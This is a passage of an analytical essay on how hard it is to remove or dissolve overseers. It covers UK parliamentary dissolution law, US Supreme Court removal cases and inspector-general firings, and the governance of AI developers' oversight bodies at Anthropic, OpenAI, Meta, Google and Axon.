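Johnson also wanted to get rid of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, under which an early election required either a two-thirds vote in the Commons or a vote of no confidence. He had asked the Commons for an election under that act three times in the autumn of 2019 and failed each time. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 repealed the 2011 act and restored the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament at the prime minister's request. Unless it is dissolved earlier, a parliament now ends five years after its first meeting.

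Section 3 of the 2022 act forbids courts to question the exercise "or purported exercise" of the powers to dissolve Parliament and call a new one, or the limits of those powers. British judges had read earlier exclusions of this kind narrowly, holding that an unlawful decision was not really a decision under the act containing the exclusion. The word "purported" is meant to prevent that reading.

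Supporters of the exclusion argued that a dissolution puts the dispute to the voters, who are better placed than judges to settle it. A lawsuit during a campaign could leave candidates unsure whether the old parliament still existed. Judges had also traditionally treated dissolution as something they could not review, so on this view the act only codified the existing position. The events of 2019 helped this case by showing how little a government can do when it can neither pass its laws nor call an election.

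Opponents objected to letting one politician choose the election date, a choice that can win votes. The House of Lords tried to require a Commons vote before any dissolution, but the Commons removed the amendment. A more serious objection is that ministers also advise on when a new parliament first meets, and the exclusion of the courts covers that decision too. A government that lost an election and delayed the meeting, as Charles II did in 1679, could argue that no court may intervene. The delay could not last long, because the government would still need the Commons to renew income tax and vote money each year, but a few months might be enough for its purposes.

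That has not happened. Rishi Sunak used the restored power to call an election for 4 July 2024 and lost heavily, and the new parliament met five days later. Section 3 does not mention prorogation, so the *Miller* ruling still applies to it. British courts can therefore stop a government from suspending Parliament for too long, but probably not from dissolving it. This distinction makes sense only because an election follows a dissolution, and it makes the date of the new parliament's first meeting the weak point.

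### American removal protection from 1935 to 2026

American courts have dealt mainly with the power to remove individual overseers. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt alleged none of them. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Hobbes held a similar view about assemblies that can be dissolved, but the Court concluded from it that Congress could limit the power to dismiss. Humphrey had died before the ruling, so his heirs received his back pay and nobody was reinstated.

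Congress then created many more agencies with the same removal protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court refused to extend that protection to the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but left it in place for commissions with several members.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July. On 22 September the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) suspended that reinstatement while the justices considered the case, and on 29 June 2026 she lost by six votes to three. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concludes that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in the government's name. It holds that the president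 may remove at will anyone who exercises such power on his behalf, and it overrules what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. They include, on a list in the dissent that the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) relays, the regulators of nuclear power and of the stock market. The ruling left several kinds of official outside its reach or undecided:

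- Congress may still set up independent bodies that exercise no executive power, such as ones that investigate and inform on its behalf.
- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, may be a special case because of its history.
- The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.
- It did not expressly decide the position of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official.

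On the same day, the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order keeping Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her post until her lawsuit ends. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025, alleging that she had made false statements on mortgage documents, which she denied. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that without that chance, a rule requiring cause would become "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Ballotpedia). Removal protection does very little for overseers if the overseen party can allege a cause and act on it before anyone checks.

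Lawyers disagree about how much *Trump v. Cook* settled. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Court upheld the governors' protection, but according to the National Law Review, the constitutional question is still open. The second reading is safer for anyone relying on the protection, because Cook could still lose once a court examines the facts.

Lower courts have begun to decide how *Slaughter* applies to less senior staff. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor and the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and opponent of Trump. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that the judge rejected the argument that the Constitution overrides civil service law for such officials. The department says it will appeal, and International Business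 Times UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey* notes that it may still dismiss prosecutors if it follows the legal procedure. In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). These rulings may not last. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that parts of *Slaughter* are "exceptionally broad" and name no exception for the civil service.

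### An overseer whom nobody can remove

The majority in *Slaughter* made a serious argument for letting an elected president dismiss officials. If he is responsible for everyone who uses executive power, voters know whom to blame "and whom to fire" when things go badly. If some of those officials are independent of him, he and they can blame each other. The Court also thought that protecting officials from the president does not make them neutral and often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

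Humphrey's career supports this argument. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman whose main qualification seems to have been party loyalty, and who had close connections to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. His party lost the White House in the 1932 election, but the law restricted the new president's power to remove him. An overseer may also be lazy or mistaken, and if nobody can remove him, he isn't accountable to anyone.

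FTC commissioners were never quite in that position, because they served fixed terms and a president could remove them for neglect or misconduct. More importantly, the Court's argument shows that an overseer should answer to someone, but not necessarily to the party he oversees. The argument is strongest for an agency like the FTC, which mainly checks companies, because companies do not choose their own regulator when it answers to the president.

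An inspector general, by contrast, investigates the president's own administration. If the president dismisses one, voters are supposed to punish him at the next election, but they may never learn what the inspector would have found, and a second-term president will not be running again. Even Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

Congress can avoid this problem by giving only itself the power to remove an overseer. It already does this with the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending and serves a fixed term. *Slaughter* appears to allow oversight bodies of this kind, as long as they investigate and report but do not enforce the law. This protection is weaker when the president's party also controls Congress.

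### The inspectors general

Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress then changed the law in 2022 to require, according to Law & Crime, that a president give it 30 days' notice of a dismissal and detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or the reasons. TribLive reports that each got the same two-sentence email, which mentioned "changing priorities", and that the firings included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments.

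Eight of the fired inspectors general sued in February. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). To get their jobs back, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair. She reasoned that if she reinstated them, Trump could give the proper notice and remove them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

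This reasoning shows that a purely procedural protection may be worth little. The notice was meant to give Congress a month to object while the inspector was still at work. After Trump skipped it, the court treated the shortness of that month as a reason not to restore it. The court's test also considered the harm to the inspectors, although most of the harm from a missing overseer falls on the public.

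Reyes put off ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, in July 2026, almost 18 months after the firings, she was still arranging how the two sides would ask for a final judgment. By then, Trump had nominated successors to several of the plaintiffs.

The offices kept working after the firings. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), which audits the Defense Department and whose head was among those fired, says it issued 93 oversight reports and advisories, with 353 recommendations, in the six months to September 2025. It also completed 16 investigations of alleged misconduct or reprisals. This is good evidence that firing the head of a large office does not stop its routine work. But the number of reports does not show whether the office avoided subjects that might annoy the president.

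The Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into the department's staff cuts, and Trump later replaced her. Government Executive also reports that the new inspector general for the Veterans Affairs Department had been a senior adviser to its secretary, whose department she would now investigate. Both offices survived, but the president changed who ran them. No court had to approve this, because the law lets him choose an acting head from the staff of any inspector general's office.

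### A board without a quorum and a board without members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance programmes, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The dismissals of January 2025 removed its three Democrats and left one Republican, so the board could no longer open new inquiries or publish reports in its own name. Its staff continued existing projects and later that year published, under their own authority, a report on facial recognition at airports.

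Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 a district judge held that the law implicitly protected them from dismissal, even though it does not mention removal, and ordered their reinstatement. An appeals court suspended the order that summer, and the board again had no quorum.

Closing down a watchdog can cause a government problems abroad, and closing the board seemed likely to do so. The European Union's 2023 decision to let companies send personal data to the United States relies partly on the board's reviews. In September 2025, however, an EU court rejected a challenge to that decision, judging it on the facts as they stood in 2023. For the time being, the data could still go to the United States, even though the board was no longer scrutinizing the American government.

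The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection because it was created by executive order, not by statute. Its members, who were officials and outside experts, investigated serious hacks, and in 2024 the board blamed Microsoft for a preventable break-in to government email. In January 2025 it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had reached at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Department of Homeland Security then dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, and the inquiry stopped.

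The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency kept tracking the hackers, and in August 2025 they and allied governments published a technical warning about their methods. But the dismissals ended the independent inquiry into why the companies and the government had failed to prevent the break-ins. The department dismissed every committee at once, so the timing is poor evidence that it wanted to end this inquiry in particular. Its motive hardly mattered, though, because the board's members had no removal protection on which to base a lawsuit.

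### Who holds the post during the lawsuit

| Overseer | Removed or suspended | Time to the main ruling | Position meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | September 2019 | 2 weeks | Not sitting | Sat again the next day |
| William Humphrey | October 1933 | Over 19 months | Out of office; died in 1934 | Back pay for his heirs |
| Inspectors general | January 2025 | 8 months | Out of office | Dismissal unlawful, no reinstatement |
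| Rebecca Slaughter | March 2025 | 15 months | Out for most of the time | Lost |
| Maurene Comey | July 2025 | 15 months | Out of office; took another job | Reinstatement on paper, back pay |
| Lisa Cook | August 2025 | 10 months | In office | Stays until her lawsuit ends |

The courts decided *Miller* quickly because everyone knew that a ruling after 14 October would be useless. The American cases had no such date, and their outcomes depended less on speed than on who held the post during the litigation. A district judge let Cook stay while she sued, and an appeals court and then the Supreme Court refused to disturb this, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts. The delay helped her because she could keep voting on interest rates while the case continued. Slaughter also won at first, but once the Supreme Court suspended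 her reinstatement, the delay helped the president.

A court that can award only back pay does little to deter a government from dissolving an oversight body. The judge in Comey's case ordered about five months' salary, paid from public funds rather than by whoever fired her. A government that wants to stop a damaging inquiry can easily afford that. Losing in court may embarrass it, but by then the inquiry is over or led by someone friendlier to the government.

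Congress can still discourage dismissals without limiting the president's right to make them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum before a commission may act, and that the Senate could then refuse to confirm the president's replacements. This would work for a body whose decisions the president wants. If he fired a regulator's commissioners, the regulator could not issue the rules he favoured until the Senate confirmed new members. For a watchdog, a quorum rule has the opposite effect, as happened with the privacy board. A president who wants to silence a watchdog only has to fire enough members to break the quorum and then not nominate replacements.

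## What AI developers' governing documents say about ending their oversight bodies

AI developers write most of the rules that protect their own overseers. No statute requires Anthropic to let an outside trust elect its directors, or Meta to let outsiders review what it removes from Facebook. If a company tried to close such a body, a court would first look at the governing certificate of incorporation, trust agreement or charter and determine who had enough votes to change it.

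*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices in setting up such a body: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The power to end the board is not a separate choice, although legal structure and resources largely determine it. Managers can reorganise a committee inside the company far more easily than a separate legal entity with its own money. Google's 2019 council was not a separate legal entity and had no independent funding.

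### Anthropic's trust as founded in 2023

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Directors of such a company may put safety ahead of profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the public cannot hold them to the stated purpose. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023.

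The trust has five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the company had no formal say in choosing trustees after that first group. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026.

The trustees' power rests on a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The number of directors they could elect was to grow with time and with the money the company raised, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but the published terms give them no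 veto.

The trustees therefore cannot stop the release of a dangerous model themselves. They would have to proceed in stages:

1. They learn that the company is about to do something reckless.
2. They ask the directors they elected to stop it, and replace any who refuse.
3. Those directors outvote the rest of the board.
4. The board gives the chief executive an order, and dismisses him if he disobeys.

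NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes the same point about the last stage, that the trust can act against the chief executive only through the board. Each stage takes time, and the first depends on information the company controls.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed it to be changed. It expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree to most changes. But it also included provisions it called "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust's power grew.

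### Whether a failsafe makes the trust powerless

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, published a post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajorities were. Without the figures, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked.

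Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Amending the certificate to modify the trust required a vote that reached a defined level, the "Transfer Approval Threshold". He thought the thresholds were the only new information that was even moderately important. All his concerns remained in some form, but he considered finding nothing worse "a small positive update".

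The protection a threshold gives depends on who owns the stock, so knowing the threshold was not enough. In a hypothetical company, ending a trust takes 75 per cent of the votes. If the founders have 30 per cent and the largest investor has 28, either can save the trust by voting no. Under the same rule, if the founders have 60 per cent and the investor has 20, the two can end the trust together over everyone else's objections.

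The trust agreement also allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough, to enforce the trust. Someone needs this right because a trust with a purpose but no named beneficiaries has nobody else to complain if its trustees neglect their duties. But the same right might let a company sue its overseers for being too strict.

In response to the general charge, Anthropic says the override is deliberate. Few people get a new institution right on the first attempt, and trustees who choose their own successors answer to no one. If they became incompetent, or a faction captured the trust, a company with no override would be stuck with them. The US Supreme Court raised much the same concern about unaccountable officials when it ruled on the Federal Trade Commission.

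This is a good reason to have some override, but stockholders could reach a supermajority against a trust that is doing its job at their expense as well as against one that has gone wrong. A high threshold helps if the voters have different interests, because their agreement is then some evidence that the trustees are at fault. It helps less if nearly all of them lose money when the trustees delay a product. A rule could also require stated grounds, or two votes held a year apart to give the trustees time to finish what they were doing. The terms Anthropic published in 2023 required only a large enough majority.

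### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, which separate voting power from financial interest to an unusual degree.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and others including the co-founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
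| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | To elect and remove a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the trust now elects four of the seven directors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion.

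The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 246 million Class A shares for each of them, including some stock options. Together, the seven founders hold roughly an eighth of the company at the offer price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would not reduce the 50.1 per cent, and that issuing new stock cannot dilute that figure.

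Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. On ordinary matters, four founders who agree can outvote all other stockholders. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, so a deadlock would give public investors influence they otherwise lack.

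Those ordinary matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders cannot elect or dismiss the other four. If only the class votes mattered, the trust would have the stronger position, since its four directors could outvote the founders' three on any question before the board.

Because the trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors sit on the committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

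### Who can overrule the trust now

After going through the filing in detail in his newsletter, thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together. He also reports that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity.

If he is right, the override has passed from investors to insiders. In 2023 any large enough group of stockholders could use it, and the obvious danger was that investors would end the trust because it was costing them money. Outside investors are now much less able to do that, because public stockholders cannot outvote the founders, and partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which ordinarily has no vote.

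The trust is now better protected against people who want a quick profit, but less protected against the company's own leaders. Under a supermajority of all stock, founders with an eighth of the shares would have needed many allies, whereas now they need their employees. Anthropic's executives, who include several of the founders, decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. The trust exists partly in case those executives misjudge the danger of a model, and they would then be asking their own staff to side with them.

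Employees might not agree. Some joined because of the company's stated mission, and those with the most votes have given away the most stock, so a delayed release would cost them less than an ordinary stockholder. Persuading thousands of people to abolish a safety body would also be hard to keep quiet. But loyalty to a chief executive can be as strong a motive as money, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. The protection employees provide also depends on the majority required of each class.

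Delaware law may also help the trustees. It ordinarily requires a company's board to approve a change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it, so four directors who supported the trust could refuse to put its abolition to a vote. Trustees therefore have a reason to choose supportive directors before a dispute starts. The board's refusal would not help if the founders and employees could act through the trust agreement instead, as the 2023 failsafe seemed to allow for some changes.

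The balance will shift if the founders leave. The Class F share lapses once the company the seven founders jointly own has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that another 450 days must pass before Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. Class E ends with Class F, but Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though he thinks its members make it more of a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

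The membership partly supports his view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Lichtenberg lists four trustees serving in October 2026: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Trustees with these backgrounds can still ask good questions about a model, but trustees without technical experience of AI have to rely more on the company's own account of the risks.

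Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to KSL, directors would then still have to follow the public benefit provisions. However, the body best able to enforce that duty would be gone.

Stockholders could still sue directors who fail to balance the public benefit with profit. Delaware law allows this if they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so the listing made such a lawsuit possible for thousands more investors. These lawsuits are still a weak substitute for the trust, because Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and an investor could equally sue because the company has been too cautious.

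Going public also makes the trust harder to end, because a listed company has to disclose changes to its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic could not abolish the trust and leave outsiders to discover it months later in Delaware's records.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later created a company that it controlled. In an October 2025 reorganisation, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the company's shares. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so it has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four out of seven.

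The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the company's own rules would permit the release. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power and would have to work through a board majority to get the same result.

The weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The other members of his committee sat on both boards.

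If the company's board approved a risky model, most of the same people would have to change their minds when meeting as the Foundation's board for the Foundation to overrule it. If they refused, no outsider could tell whether they had reconsidered the decision or just repeated it. A company has little reason to get rid of an overseer run by mostly the same people as its own board.

The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and a nonprofit's board can normally reorganise its committees as it likes. What stops it here is a set of commitments to two public officials. Delaware's attorney general set out conditions in a statement of no objection to the reorganisation, and California's did so in a memorandum of understanding. The conditions include the following:

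- The Foundation keeps its power over the company's board.
- The safety committee stays with the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of stockholders.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
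- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Kolter already met half of the condition about separate directors, so OpenAI had to find only one more person. The other directors could still outvote the two of them.

Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments or the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI's does not let the company or its investors release themselves by a vote. To change it, OpenAI would in practice need the attorneys general to agree, or at least not to contest the change.

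Attorneys general can protect the committee's existence better than they can police its conduct. If the Foundation abolished the committee, an attorney general could point to a plain breach. But they might have no case against a committee that met every month and never stopped anything, because a judge would have to decide that a particular model was too dangerous. Attorneys general are also elected politicians with many other duties, and they would have to find out about a problem, want to pursue it and win before the release they object to is long past.

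### Meta's board and the terms of its money

Of these bodies, Meta's Oversight Board has the strictest rule on amendments, because its own members must agree to any change to its charter. Meta's stockholders and staff have no override like those at Anthropic.

Meta does not need a clause that lets it dissolve its Oversight Board, because its commitment to fund the board runs only to 2028. The money it added in May 2026 was less than half of what it had earlier promised for a single year. Any company can shrink an overseer by cutting its funding, without changing its charter. With fewer staff, the board would hear fewer cases, even though its members would keep all their protections against dismissal.

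The table sets the terms of the standing bodies side by side.

| Body | Who appoints its members | How members leave | Source of money | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first five | One-year terms | None from its share in Anthropic | The founders with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading; a supermajority of stockholders under the 2023 terms |
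| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Its own directors decide | Its stake in OpenAI | Its own directors, subject to the attorneys general |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board decides | The Foundation | The Foundation's board, subject to the attorneys general |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board and its trustees, after Meta chose the first few | The trustees may remove them for misconduct | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Trustees, Meta and the board must all agree to amend the charter; Meta alone can stop paying |

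### Evaluators and auditors

The arrangements developers announced in the autumn of 2026 have much weaker protection. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as keeping this promise but making the rest of Amodei's plan to slow AI development depend on the whole industry.

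A company can abandon a promise of this kind whenever it wants. Either developer could dismiss its evaluators without amending its certificate of incorporation or getting stockholder approval. A contract could make that harder, for example by giving the evaluators a fixed term and a right to publish their findings if the company ended it early. The right to publish would matter more than the fixed term, because a company that wants to hide a finding may be willing to pay damages for breaking the contract, but dismissing the evaluators would not keep the finding hidden if they could then publish it.

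On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can replace its auditor and its directors can dissolve the committee. They would risk annoying a president who can make trouble for them in other ways, but that risk lasts only while he cares about the accord, and his successor may not care about it.

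Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law. A developer covered by the law cannot end the requirement itself. The state legislature could repeal it, Congress could override it, or a court could strike it down. Companies may push for any of these, but they would have to do so in public and persuade people who do not work for them.

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't protect any particular auditor. If a developer can choose its auditor and drop one that reports a serious fault, the law may produce the kind of reports that Gujarat's plants paid for. Rules on who picks and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone repeats the tests, would affect how strict the audits are more than the duty itself.

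### How safety frameworks score on oversight

Developers also describe their oversight in safety frameworks, where they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria cover oversight, including whether a board committee supervises decisions about risk and whether another body outside the board also does so.

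The companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most could have improved a good deal by adopting their competitors' practices, but a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent.

The scores are for written commitments, which a company may ignore. They also don't show how hard an oversight body is to dissolve, because a company can earn credit for having one whether abolishing it would take a public official's consent or just an email from the chief executive. Anthropic's trust looks the same on this measure under the investors' override of 2023 and the insiders' override of 2026.

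Companies can easily change the frameworks because they wrote them. A California law passed in 2025 makes this slightly harder by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer may still delete a promise of outside oversight, but it must publicly explain why.

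## What happened when oversight bodies clashed with AI developers

A developer may hesitate to use its legal right to dissolve an oversight body, or may find a way around a body it has no right to dissolve. The few disputes that became public involved bodies with very different powers, from Google's council, which could only advise, to OpenAI's board, which could dismiss the chief executive.

### Google's council and Google's employees

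Google chose all eight members of its 2019 council and gave them no power over its products. Its own employees started a dispute before the council had met. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days.

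Dropping James would have angered conservatives and keeping her would have angered Google's staff, so Google dissolved the whole council. The council had not reviewed anything, so Google's conduct did not visibly change. In February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. If the council had still been meeting, it might have objected in public, but Google could have ignored it.

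This case shows that employees can make an oversight body too troublesome to keep, so staff pressure protects a body only if the staff want it to survive. The case is poor evidence about what happens when an overseer criticises a developer, because the council never criticised Google.

### Axon's ethics board and the armed drone

In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts who could advise the company but not veto products. In 2019 the board recommended against facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

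In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone that could fire a Taser. On 24 May, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, a much broader plan than the one the board had just rejected. Board members, who had little warning, publicly criticised the plan the same day.

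The board could not veto the project, but Axon paused it on 5 June, within days of the members' objection. Nine of the twelve members resigned at about the same time. Others had also criticized the project, so it is uncertain how much the board influenced the decision, but an ethics board's criticism of its own company makes a better news story than criticism from an outside group that was always hostile.

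By resigning, the nine gave up any say over Axon's next product. Axon later set up a new advisory council on ethics and equity. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, a use the old board had persuaded Axon to forgo. Axon called the test early field research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, objected that there had been too little public debate.

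Axon's restraint on facial recognition therefore lasted about three and a half years after most of the board had left. But it was a voluntary promise, and when Axon changed its mind, the people who had obtained the promise could only complain to journalists.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much legal power as an oversight body can have. Its directors chose their own successors and controlled the business completely. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that the directors apparently owed investors nothing beyond pursuing the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. OpenAI had told all investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

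On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns were at least part of the reason, along with a clash between Altman and one director, Helen Toner, over a research paper in which she had praised a competitor's approach to safety. The directors gave few details at the time, and their motives are still disputed.

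Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the business but had no vote on Altman's dismissal and learned of it only minutes beforehand. It responded by offering jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to their colleagues. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

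On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

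Altman returned two days later, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, though nobody had used a legal power to remove them. Their power to dismiss a chief executive did not let them make anyone work for his successor, and without its researchers the company would have done little for its investors or its mission.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would keep a large stake in the business but lose control of it. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. The board kept its legal control because of the two attorneys general, about eighteen months after employees had shown how hard that control was to use.

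OpenAI's board might have succeeded in removing Sam Altman in 2023 if it had prepared better. The directors had not secured the support of senior managers or Microsoft, and they gave employees no evidence strong enough to outweigh their loyalty to Altman and their financial interest in the company. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against sudden, unexplained action than against giving boards the power to dismiss executives.

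### Safety teams inside OpenAI

Managers can end an internal team just by reassigning its members. OpenAI has done this at least three times since 2024.

| Team | Task | When it ended | What happened to its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | May 2024 | Its two leaders resigned; others joined different research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | October 2024 | Its head left; others joined different teams |
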